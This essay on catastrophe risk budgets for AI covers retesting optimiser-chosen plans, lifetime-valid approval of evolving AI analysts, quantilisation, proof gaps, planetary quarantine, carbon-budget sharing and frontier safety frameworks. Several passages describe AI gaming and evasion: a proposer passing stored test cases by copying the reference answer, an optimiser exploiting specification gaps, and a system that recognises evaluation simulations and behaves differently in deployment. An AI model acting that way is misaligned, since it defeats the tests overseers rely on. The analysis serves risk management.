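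A third method is to test the plan again after the search has chosen it, using data that played no part in the choice. In the 1,000-plan example, a dangerous plan has a 1% chance of getting through 44 new trials without a failure. If the optimiser moves on to its next choice whenever a plan fails, it may try every dangerous plan that passed the first check, but on average there is only one, so the total risk is at most about 10⁻³, compared with 6.3 × 10⁻² without the retest. This works only if the new trials don't share the first check's mistakes.

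### A guarantee for any number of updates

Each new version of an AI system also comes from a search, often by the system itself. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* applies the idea of fresh tests to an endless series of versions. The systems it studies analyse data, for instance to decide whether a copy of a drug is equivalent to the original, and the risk it controls is the false-positive rate of those decisions.

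1. The tester freezes the proposed version.
2. The tester simulates new studies in which the correct answer is negative, under many different scenarios.
3. For each scenario, the tester calculates an upper limit on the version's false-positive rate. For proposal number r, the chance that a limit is wrong may be at most δᵣ.
4. The tester approves the version only if every limit is at or below 4.52%, slightly less than the 5% target.

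Proposal r gets the share δᵣ = 6(δ − δ₀)/(π²r²), and the shares add up to δ − δ₀. In the paper, δ is 0.005, and δ₀ = 0.001 covers possible errors about a standard analysis used as the reference. The first proposal gets 0.0024 and the tenth 0.000024, and refused proposals also use up their shares. The theorem is that the chance of ever approving a version above the 4.52% limit in any tested scenario is at most δ, however many proposals there are.

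The division holds regardless of who proposes the versions or why, even if the proposer is an optimiser or an adversary trying to get a bad version approved. The test data do not exist until the version is frozen, so no search can have adapted the version to them, and a bad version passes test r with probability at most δᵣ. By the union bound, the probability that a bad version passes any of the tests is at most the sum of these shares.

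Without these steps, the guarantee fails. If the proposer can read a stored set of test cases, it can submit a version that passes the test by copying the reference analysis on those cases but gives a false positive on everything else. Fresh data are not enough if every test has the same 5% allowance, because the chance of at least one wrong approval grows with each attempt.

The guarantee also requires a version to decide each study in one binding run, since rerunning it until the answer is positive is a different procedure, and to carry no memory from one study to the next. It covers only the tested scenarios. In the drug example, approved versions stayed within 5% in at least 666 of 690 other scenarios, and the worst reached 5.8%. The simulated studies must also match real ones, and the version must not be able to tell them apart. That last condition may be the hardest for capable systems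 to meet. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A system that recognises a simulation could behave well there and differently in use, and the theorem does not protect against that.

The paper notes that the method works for any risk with a valid upper limit. Under the paper's formula, a new grid optimiser with a true blackout risk of 10⁻⁴ over five years would need about 1.1 million simulated five-year periods per scenario to pass reliably against a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. At a tenth of a second per instruction, that would take almost two years on 1,000 computers. The hundredth update would need about 2.5 million simulated periods per scenario.

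### Searching less hard

The operator can also restrict the search. *Embedded Agency* discusses quantilisation, in which a system picks at random from the best few per cent of a trusted set of actions instead of taking the very best. In the 1,000-plan example:

| The system picks | Risk |
|---|---|
| At random from all passing plans | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| At random from the best-rewarded 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
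| At random from the best-rewarded 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| The best-rewarded plan | 6.3 × 10⁻² |

Picking at random from the top 10% of plans makes no plan more than ten times as likely as picking at random from all plans, so the risk can rise at most tenfold. This holds even if nobody knows which plans are dangerous. The method gives up some reward on every decision, and a tenfold increase may still be too much for a system that issues 525,600 instructions. Khattar and colleagues tried a similar idea on the robot arm, choosing at random with a preference for high scores. With the best setting for each type of error, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%, from 9.5% to 7.2% and from 9.8% to 8.2%.

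A looser restriction may not help. Developers often penalise a model in training for moving too far on average from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this penalty does not fix a reward whose extreme errors are frequent enough. The average distance can stay small while a few very unlikely actions become much more likely, which the top-10% rule prevents.

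### What a proof leaves to exploit

If a proof shows that no plan the system can choose violates the specification, the system has no flawed estimate to exploit when it searches for the best plan. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) makes this case for software written by AI agents. A small verified checker must accept every result, so an agent cannot pass by exploiting a bug in the large program that searched for the proof. This is a strong reply because the proof gives a bound that covers every plan at once.

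The search can still find plans for which the proof's assumptions are wrong. Suppose the world model understates the blackout risk of 1 schedule in 10,000, and those schedules are also cheaper than the rest. An optimiser that picks the cheapest of 1,000 random schedules has about a 10% chance of picking one of them, compared with 0.01% for a single schedule picked at random. The share of the budget for world-model error therefore has to cover the plans the system will choose, and the model's record on ordinary plans is weak evidence about those.

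Implementation errors are the easiest to look for in advance. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing the checking program with many unusual inputs before training a model against it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* still requires trusting a few basic programs and, above all, the specifications, where it recommends focusing human attention.

Gaps in a specification are also more dangerous when the system searches for the best plan. The earlier definition of a blackout, a week of consecutive hours without power, missed a two-week outage with one hour of power a day. Under an ordinary controller, that pattern would be an unlikely coincidence. But an optimiser that has to avoid week-long blackouts as cheaply as possible could restore power for one hour a day on purpose, so reviewers should look first for gaps that would save money if exploited.

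## How could one total be divided among companies and countries?

The grid's operator can move risk allowance from one team to another because it employs or pays them all. Nobody has that power over rival companies or governments, so a total that covers several of them needs a division they will accept and keep to. Space agencies tried this from the 1960s to the 1980s, when they divided up an allowed one-in-a-thousand chance of contaminating Mars.

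### Planetary quarantine

Microbes that travel to Mars on a spacecraft could multiply there, and scientists who later found life would not know whether it came from Earth. In 1964, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, set risk limits for each spacecraft, so the total risk still depended on how many flew. A lander had to have less than a 10⁻⁴ chance of carrying a single living organism, and an unsterilised flyby or orbiter could have at most a 3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of hitting the planet by accident.

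In 1966, a COSPAR subcommittee recommended that all countries' missions together have at most a 10⁻³ chance of contaminating a planet during its "period of biological exploration", the years scientists would need to search it for life. COSPAR formally adopted the limit in 1969, with a period ending in 1988, according to Tennen's *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) gives the national shares: 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the United States, the same for the Soviet Union, and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for all other countries together. These add up to 10⁻³, so COSPAR kept no reserve.

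Each country then divided its share among its own missions. In the US, NASA's planetary quarantine officer based each allocation on the type of mission and the number of similar missions NASA expected to fly. A contractor kept a running estimate of the chance that earlier missions had already contaminated each planet. The two Viking missions to Mars started with allocations of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ each. After several successful Mariner missions, the officer raised their combined allocation to 2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly half the American share. This was a fair transfer of unused risk if the Mariner flights had turned out to be less risky than their allocations, but if the only reason was that nothing had gone wrong, it was the same mistake as resetting a budget after a safe year.

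### The model behind the total

The numbers came from a model by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman, who wanted a 99.9% chance that scientists could finish a programme of experiments before contaminating Mars. The programme consisted of 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 biological experiments (National Research Council, *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars*, 2006). The standard assumed that as many as 60 missions might be needed to settle whether Mars had life (Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan, *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, 1968).

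Under the 1964 limits, this programme's 30 flybys and orbiters, at 3 × 10⁻⁵ each, could use 9 × 10⁻⁴ of the 10⁻³ total if every accidental impact contaminated Mars. That would leave 10⁻⁴ for the 60 landers, which together have up to a 6 × 10⁻³ chance of carrying a living organism. The programme would then stay within the total only if at most 1 in 60 of those organisms contaminated Mars.

Sagan and Coleman estimated that chance with a simple formula:

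P(contamination) ≈ m × P_g,

where m is the average number of living organisms a mission releases and P_g is the chance that any one of them survives, multiplies and spreads. Engineers worked out m from the number of microbes on the spacecraft before cleaning, the fraction that sterilisation leaves alive, and the chances that a microbe survives the flight, reaches the surface and escapes from the spacecraft. Laboratory tests could help with most of these factors, but not with P_g. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967), in *Contamination of Mars*, describe how COSPAR's study group chose its values in 1964. Each member present gave a best estimate of every factor, and the group discussed the results until it settled on a limit.

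The original model put no upper limit on the number of launches. Sherry and Trauth (1966), in *A Model for Planetary Quarantine Requirements*, added one and found that for some reasonable inputs no level of sterility was good enough, because they required a high probability of both completing the programme and keeping the planet clean. Suppose scientists need one successful lander and can launch three, each with a 90% chance of working. The chance that all three fail is 10⁻³, which uses up the whole allowance even if every lander is sterile. A catastrophe budget should therefore cover only catastrophe, and the project's chance of success should have a separate target.

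Sherry and Trauth's example also divides the allowance unusually. Landers, with 48% of the threat, get 10% of the allowance, while the vehicles that carry them to Mars, with 12% of the threat, get 40%. The ARINC method would have given the landers the largest share. Sherry and Trauth's rule makes more sense between rivals, because an actor cannot get a bigger share by being more dangerous.

### Why COSPAR abandoned the total

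In the early 1960s, L. D. Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory put the chance that a released microbe would grow on Mars at about 1. In 1978, an American scientific committee put it below 10⁻¹⁰ for the surface outside the polar regions. A mission with a share of 10⁻⁴ would have to keep its chance of releasing a microbe to about 10⁻⁴ under the first estimate, but could release a million microbes under the second.

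| Chance that one released organism grows | Average number a mission may release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 million |

The same share could require extremely thorough sterilisation or almost none. Dividing the total more carefully would not have helped, because the uncertainty was in working out what engineers had to do to meet a given share.

A later expert group showed that the calculation was a weak constraint. *Assessment of the 1978 Report* (National Academies Press) describes the group's example, a lander with 100 square metres of surface and 100,000 microbes on every square centimetre. With plausible values for survival and release, and a growth probability of 10⁻¹⁰, this lander would still meet a limit of 10⁻³. The group called the attempt to assign a meaningful probability futile.

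NASA proposed a replacement in 1982, and COSPAR accepted it in 1984. The new policy sorts missions into five categories by destination and type, with requirements for each. Tennen notes that it removed the overall limit. Under later versions, a Mars lander that doesn't look for life has to be as clean as the Viking landers were before their final heat treatment, and one that does has to be as clean as they were afterwards. Inspectors can check this with swabs, but COSPAR no longer controls the total risk because the rule doesn't limit the number of landers. Twice as many compliant landers could bring up to twice the risk.

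The old formula also assumed that each microbe's chance of thriving was independent of the others'. Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, objected that all the microbes face the same unknown planet. Suppose there is a 10⁻⁴ chance that Mars is hospitable to every microbe, and otherwise it is hospitable to none. A million microbes then have the same 10⁻⁴ chance of contaminating Mars as one microbe, but the formula gives 100 for the million, which can't be a probability. If the main uncertainty is about Mars, a second careless country adds little to the risk from the first. Adding the national shares is still safe, by the union bound, but it may greatly overstate the total risk.

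### When one country ignores its share

The Soviet Union took part in COSPAR, but American scientists doubted that it followed the limits, partly because of how it steered its spacecraft. American planners aimed the whole craft to miss the planet and then pushed only the lander onto a collision course, so if the craft failed before then, all of it would fly past. Soviet planners aimed the whole craft at the planet and relied on the unsterilised main body to steer away at the end. The Soviet probe Venus 3 lost radio contact before it reached Venus in 1966, and American scientists believed that both its main body and its lander crashed. Another Soviet probe, Zond 2, may have hit Mars in 1965. A senior Soviet scientist said that it would miss by 1,500 kilometres, which was within the tracking error.

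A single risky mission can use up the whole budget. If Zond 2 had a 10% chance of hitting Mars, and a hit had a 1% chance of contaminating the planet, that flight alone carried a risk of 10⁻³. No other country could have flown a mission to Mars afterwards without exceeding the total.

In *Planetary Contamination II* (1967), Bruce Murray, Merton Davies and Phillip Eckman argued that costly American precautions could not reduce the chance of contamination below the level Soviet missions had already created. They concluded that the US should limit its own contribution to some fraction of the Soviet one, which would make its missions cheaper and quicker. Sagan and colleagues replied that estimates of the probabilities were uncertain by factors of 100 or more, and that the burden of proof should fall on those who wanted to relax the standards.

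Murray and his colleagues were right that the US alone could not restore the total, but American precautions could still be worth almost as much as they would have been without the Soviet missions. Suppose Soviet missions had a 1% chance of contaminating Mars and American missions an independent 0.1% chance. If NASA cut its risk to 0.01%, the total would fall by 0.089 percentage points, compared with 0.09 if the Soviet missions had never flown.

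The argument for matching a careless rival is much stronger if the risks share one unknown. If Soviet microbes had certainly reached Mars, and any microbe would thrive there if Mars were hospitable, sterilising American landers would achieve nothing. So the argument depends on how correlated the risks are and whether the rival's risk has already materialised, and in 1967 nobody knew either.

### Sharing a carbon budget

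Climate policy has a total to divide because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. The 2021 assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the rise at about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. A temperature limit therefore implies a limit on cumulative emissions, and it hardly matters for warming who emits a tonne or when. The Global Carbon Project's 2025 assessment estimated that people could emit another 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 and still have a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. That is about four years of emissions at the current rate.

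Countries disagree about how to divide a global carbon budget. The table applies the main rules to the United States, using rounded public data and excluding emissions from land use. The US produces about 13% of current emissions, has 4.2% of the world's people and accounts for 440 billion of the roughly 1,900 billion tonnes of CO2 that countries have emitted since 1850.

| Rule | US share of the remaining 170 billion tonnes |
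|---|---|
| In proportion to current emissions | 22 billion |
| Equal per person | 7 billion |
| Ability to pay, comparing economies by purchasing power | 5 billion |
| Ability to pay, comparing economies at market exchange rates | −80 billion |
| Historical responsibility | −350 billion |

To divide the budget by ability to pay, I assumed that without cuts, emissions would continue at today's rate for 25 years, and that each country makes cuts in proportion to the size of its economy. The US has about 15% of the world economy by purchasing power and 26% at market exchange rates, and its share of the budget is positive using the first figure but negative using the second. Dividing by historical responsibility gives everyone an equal share of past and future emissions combined, and the US has already used far more than its share. A country with a negative share has to remove carbon from the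 air or pay others to emit less.

Each country can find a defensible sharing rule that favours it. India has about 8% of the world's emissions and 18% of its people, while the US has about 13% of emissions and 4% of people. Together they would get about 21% of the budget if it were shared by current emissions, or 22% if it were shared by population. If each country used the rule that favoured it, they would claim 31%. Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen (2018), in *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges*, found this pattern in real pledges. The pledged emissions for 2030 added up to about what the world would emit if every country picked the least strict of five sharing rules. If countries continued to do this, warming might reach about 2.3°C.

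One remedy proposed for climate budgets lets countries choose their own rules but has them apply those rules to a stricter goal. If every country picked its favourite share of a 1.1°C budget, warming could reach 1.5°C. This might be the most useful lesson for AI, because it doesn't require rivals to agree on what is fair. If developers' self-chosen shares of a 10⁻³ total add up to twice that, the body that sets the total could announce 5 × 10⁻⁴ so that the shares add up to about 10⁻³.

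### The same rules for AI developers

| Rule | Favours | Who could measure it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current activity, such as computing power used | The largest developers | Data-centre operators or a regulator with their records | Growing quickly before anyone fixes the shares |
| Equal per person | Populous countries | Census offices | Nothing that a developer does |
| Ability to pay | Small or poor developers | Financial auditors | Moving risky work into a small subsidiary |
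| Historical responsibility | New entrants and developers with clean records | Incident investigators | Avoiding incidents, but also hiding them |

COSPAR's split was closest to the first rule, because it gave 88% of the total to the two countries with the main planetary programmes. This rule is probably the easiest to agree on, since the actors who could block a deal keep their position. But it is a poor rule for a catastrophe budget, because it permits the developer taking the most risk to continue.

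Equal shares per person would give the US 4% of the world's AI risk budget, although many of the leading developers are American. Those developers would have to obtain most of their allowance from other countries. The fairness argument for equal shares is strong, since a global catastrophe would harm people everywhere, most of whom have no say in what the developers do.

All four rules are harder to apply to catastrophe risk than to carbon emissions. Governments can calculate emissions from fuel records and add them across countries. Nobody can measure a developer's catastrophe risk, and the developer often has the best information about it. Developers' risks also may not simply add, since several developers could depend on the same flawed technique. And a country that exceeds its carbon budget can cut more later or pay for removal, but a developer that exceeds its risk budget may cause a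 catastrophe that ends the arrangement.

A participant's size is also a worse guide to how much it matters than it is for emissions. A country with 1% of emissions that ignores its share can't add much to the total. But if five developers each have 2 × 10⁻⁴ of a 10⁻³ budget, and the smallest leaves the agreement and runs a risk of 2 × 10⁻³, the total rises to as much as 2.8 × 10⁻³. Even if the other four shut down, the total would still be twice the budget. An agreement therefore needs a way to make every capable developer take part, or at least a reserve for outsiders, which COSPAR did not have.

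### Judging risk relative to competitors

Some developers' policies are closer to the argument of Murray and his colleagues than to any sharing rule. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

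OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed this only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and promised to stay more protective than the rival. Meta's most serious category covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario. Read literally, this rule could exclude two equally dangerous models because neither would be unique, though it is unclear how Meta applies it.

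These policies set no limit on total risk, so the total can grow without breaching one. Suppose five developers each run a risk of 10⁻⁴ and a sixth runs 10⁻³. If the risks are independent, they add up to about 1.5 × 10⁻³. If the five then relax their safeguards until each runs a risk of 9 × 10⁻⁴, each is still safer than the sixth, but the total rises to about 5.5 × 10⁻³.

If the risks are perfectly correlated, nothing changes. A terrorist who wants help from an AI model will use whichever has the weakest safeguards, so extra safeguards on the others may achieve little. This is the strongest argument for judging risk relative to competitors. Williams and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't cover accidents, such as harmful health advice, which become more common as more people use unsafe models. Attackers can also combine models with different strengths to do what no single model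 could.

A company also needs to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. This is hard to establish because companies keep some safeguards secret and have difficulty assessing even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold that required stronger protection. A company that overestimates its rival's capabilities, or misses some of the rival's safeguards, will relax its own without justification. Small increases in risk that each look acceptable can also add up without anyone noticing.

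Anthropic's policy shows how much such a clause can broaden. In 2023, the policy mentioned loosening restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. By October 2024, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. In that case, Anthropic would also push for US regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy again and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

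A company that pauses alone loses influence to less careful rivals, which could raise the total risk. But every developer can reason this way at the same time, and a developer that is level with its rivals never has a significant lead. Without a shared total, the combined risk can grow without limit even if every company follows its own policy.

### A risk budget for humanity

The largest possible total would cover every threat of existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of such a catastrophe over the next hundred years, and about one in ten from AI that doesn't share human values. He argues that this level of risk is unsustainable. At one in six per century, the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe for ten centuries is 16%.

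Existential risk could be treated as a limited resource that each generation uses up. For the total over 100 centuries to stay below 10%, the average risk would have to be about 0.1% per century. Ord's estimate for this century alone is higher than 10%. To keep the total below 10% over an unlimited future, the risk per century would have to keep shrinking, just as the error allowed for each test must shrink in an endless series of tests.

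The budget would stop each generation from treating its own risk as negligible, but future people can't object if the present generation takes too much. The figures are also one person's judgement, so an error could be larger than any single developer's share. Some risks taken now also reduce later ones. An AI system that helps detect new pandemics might lower the total even if it carries some risk of its own, so the budget would need to count both effects. That would encourage developers to claim large benefits to justify more risk.

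Any unfairness in the initial division would matter less if developers could trade their shares. A regulator could issue permits that add up to the total, and a developer that can reduce risk cheaply would sell permits to one that can't. In theory, trading leads to the cheapest division of the total, as carbon markets do for emissions.

The main objection is that the market would move permits to whoever underestimates its risk most. Suppose two developers each hold permits for a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The first estimates its risk correctly, but the second's true risk is ten times its estimate, so their combined true risk is about 5.5 × 10⁻³. The second developer is likely to pay more for a permit because each one lets it do more than it should. If it buys half of the first developer's permits, the permits still add up to 10⁻³, but the combined true risk rises to about 7.8 × 10⁻³.

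A seller can also collect the money today while the harm from the buyer's system comes later, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. If a regulator allowed trading, it would be safer to trade something inspectors can count, such as computing power, and to set the safeguards separately. That would repeat COSPAR's 1984 choice, except that the regulator could still cap total computing power.

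## What would a divided budget for one AI deployment look like?

No leading AI developer seems to have published a total probability of catastrophe and divided it into shares. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the most severe risks from their models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies are meant to keep such risks at "an acceptable level".

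*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the nearest equivalent to a catastrophe budget, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored near zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has listed, so they would have little basis for sizing a reserve for those risks. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

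Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, a developer might promise to restrict access to any model that can break into well-defended computer networks by itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that this uses capability as a proxy for risk and often neglects outside factors, such as who the attackers are. Thresholds also can't be added together, so knowing that a model is below the threshold for biology and above the one for hacking doesn't give a developer the total risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that criteria for judging the combined risk are often absent or implicit.

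Some frameworks put numbers on severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That threshold would determine which events count against a budget, but a budget also needs a probability and a time period.

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code calls for risk estimates but allows a label such as "moderate" as well as a range of percentages. It also requires a safety margin to allow for problems such as a model improving after its assessment or testers failing to bring out its full abilities. The margin has a similar purpose to a reserve, but a developer can't subtract it from a risk labelled "moderate" because the label isn't a number.

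The law may even discourage companies from stating a numerical risk limit. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to keep risk acceptable is much harder to break than a promise to keep it below 10⁻³, which a regulator can compare with the evidence.

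### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Some researchers want developers to use safety cases to argue that the probability of catastrophe stays below a threshold during a deployment window, which would amount to a catastrophe budget. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the few developers using safety cases in early 2026 covered only partial or specific risks.

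OpenAI has since gone further, setting out in September 2026 how to make a safety case for training a new model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought this would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but did not know whether it would be enough. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

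OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains wider access. The budget for a single model would therefore have to be divided again at each stage, because a sandbox failure matters most when the sandbox is the main protection.

### Proposals that put numbers on AI risk

The *CENTRY* framework gives separate shares to datasets, hardware and models. It defines risk as expected harm, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion blackout counts the same as a certain $10 million loss. To turn this into a catastrophe budget, the grid's operator could count a week-long regional blackout as 1 and everything else as 0, so that expected harm equals the probability of catastrophe. The paper calls the three-way split operational, not a claim that the components are causally independent. Any risk from their interaction has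 to go into one of the three shares.

The framework also divides the chance that a component exceeds its share, using the union bound over components and time steps. Suppose the operator allows a total chance of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and checks three components every month for five years. An even split gives each of the 180 checks 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. The guarantee holds only if the monitoring software's estimates never understate the true chance by more than a known margin that is smaller than the allowance for each check. Nobody could show this for a rare catastrophe with today's methods.

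In the paper's example, an assistant gives clinicians information about medicines. It usually answers questions about drug combinations cautiously, but this time it replies that no special review is needed. The monitoring software had given such unguarded answers a 4% chance. The software infers that an unreliable data source is the probable cause and rates the dataset component at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3. A rating above 0.9 triggers the strongest response, which is to disable the source and require two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet validated the framework experimentally on a large-scale AI system.

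Probabilistic risk assessment works in the other direction, from causes up to a total. Ziosi and colleagues describe work in 2025 by Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted methods from aerospace and nuclear safety to AI. Murray and colleagues then proposed a way to produce numbers:

1. Choose representative scenarios, such as a ransomware attack on a small company.
2. Break each one into a sequence of steps and estimate the chance of each step without AI.
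3. Use benchmark results and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes each step.
4. Combine the steps into an overall estimate.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, get into the company's network in 10% of them, and cause a serious loss in a fifth of those. That is 20 serious losses a year. If AI doubles their chance of getting in, the number rises to 40. Researchers have applied this approach to nine models of cyber risk. A developer would compare such an estimate with a share of the budget, but the method doesn't set the share. Rare, severe events have little or no history from which to estimate the steps, so the numbers may have to come from expert judgement.

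There seems to be no published case in which a developer used either approach to hold a deployed system to numerical shares.

### The grid's budget

The table completes the budget for the AI system that dispatches the regional power grid. Its first five rows are the terms of the inequality that bounds a verified system's real risk.

| Share | Five years (× 10⁻⁴) | Each year (× 10⁻⁴) | Best support available today | Evidence or judgement? |
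|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified residual | 1 | 0.2 | Simulated deployments without a blackout | Evidence |
| World model | 3 | 0.6 | Reviews; comparing predictions with outcomes | Mostly judgement |
| Specification | 2 | 0.4 | Separate reviews by two teams | Judgement |
| Verifier and implementation | 1 | 0.2 | Trials with false proofs; checks that the installed version is the verified one | Partly evidence |
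| Deployment shift | 1 | 0.2 | Simulated departures from the modelled conditions | Evidence for listed conditions only |
| Reserve | 2 | 0.4 | Record of causes that earlier analyses missed | Judgement |
| Total | 10 | 2 | | |

The operator could support at most three-tenths of this budget mainly with tests. The rest would depend on people's opinions about errors they have not found.

Even the verified residual needs more testing than it seems to. If a full proof is out of reach, the operator has to rely on simulation, and 30,000 simulated deployments without a blackout support a risk below 10⁻⁴ with only 95% confidence. The remaining 5% belongs in the verifier row, but it is 500 times that row's share. If that share is split evenly between misleading samples and bugs, the operator needs about 99,000 simulated deployments without a blackout. At a tenth of a second per instruction, this takes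 two months on 1,000 computers, which a power grid operator can afford.

The table also means tighter limits on the grid's equipment. The earlier shares for the forecasting software, optimiser, communication link and control room covered both predicted failures and errors in the analysis. These errors now have their own rows, so the predicted failures of all four parts must fit within the verified residual of 10⁻⁴. In the same proportions as before, the optimiser's share falls from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.75 × 10⁻⁵. If the optimiser still produces one dangerous schedule in ten years and the control room misses 1 in 10, the backup controller may fail on only 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, instead of 6 × 10⁻³. This raises the controller's requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. With no credit for the control room, the controller would have to reach SIL 4, which some industries consider unrealistic.

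### Ten days without the monitor

A yearly share of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ a day. Suppose the monitor that watches for unmodelled conditions breaks, repairs take ten days, and the hazard rate is ten times normal during that time. The extra risk equals that of 90 normal days, 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about a quarter of the year's share.

Normal operation for the rest of the year would use the full share, so the outage takes the year over its limit. The operator should not take the difference from the reserve, since a broken monitor is foreseeable. An operator who expects one such outage a year should instead plan for a normal hazard rate about 20% lower. An outage clock like the nuclear industry's, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per outage, would give the operator two days to restore the monitor or hand over to another system.

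Assuming that the total hazard rises tenfold is pessimistic. If the monitor protects only against deployment shift, and only that row's risk rises tenfold, the outage uses a quarter of the row's yearly share but only 2.5% of the year's total budget. The operator would need to know which rows depend on the monitor before deciding how long it can be down.

### If the reviewers make the same mistakes

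Suppose the world model's share of 3 × 10⁻⁴ is justified as follows. There is a 3% chance that the model contains a fatal error, meaning one that would cause a blackout within the five years unless somebody finds it. Two teams review the model, and each misses such an error 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that the model contains a fatal error and both teams miss it is 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁴, which equals the share.

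The reviewers may have studied the same textbooks and used the same grid data, however. With the beta-factor model for shared failures, the result changes quickly:

| Misses that the two teams share | World-model risk (× 10⁻⁴) | Total of the five rows, without the reserve (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 7.9 | 12.9 |
| All | 30 | 35 |

If the teams share 20% of their misses, the world-model risk is about 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than its share of the budget and the reserve combined. Sharing just over 8% of misses is enough to use up both.

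A third review of the same kind would only reduce the risk from 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.2 × 10⁻⁴. To get back to 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 20% shared misses, the operator would have to reduce the initial chance of a fatal error from 3% to 1.1%, or each team's miss rate from 10% to 4.4%. Protection that works even when the grid model is wrong would probably be better. If relays on the power lines prevented nine out of ten of the resulting blackouts, the risk would fall to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴. But engineers also use grid models to choose relay settings, so they would need to use a different model from the optimiser's for this.

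The operator could try to measure the sharing by planting errors in copies of the model and giving them to both teams. With 100 planted errors, we would expect both teams to miss one if their misses are independent, and two or three if they share 20%, which is too close to tell apart. With 1,000 planted errors, the expected numbers are clearly different, at 10 and 26, but each team would need a lot of time to look for that many. The test could also miss the mistakes that everyone makes, because people have to think of an error before they can plant it.

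### When a share is exceeded

The right response depends on whether the operator has a higher risk estimate or an actual fault. Suppose someone shows after deployment that the review teams have 20% of their misses in common. The estimated risk then exceeds its share of the budget by 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ over five years, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶ a month. The operator can take a month to do a new review, because the excess risk over that month is less than 1% of the total budget. If the estimate is still above the share and no other row has unused budget to transfer, the operator should withdraw the optimiser.

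A confirmed fatal error is far more urgent. If the error is certain to cause a blackout at some point in the five years, and every day is equally likely, the risk is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ a day. Two days of operation would use more than the whole budget, so the operator has to switch to another system at once. The grid therefore needs a conventional dispatch program and staff who still practise using it, because a rushed change to an unfamiliar system could also cause a blackout.

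When someone finds a cause that nobody had listed, the operator gives it a share from the reserve. The operator then has to consider whether the remaining reserve is large enough, because one omission is evidence that there are others.

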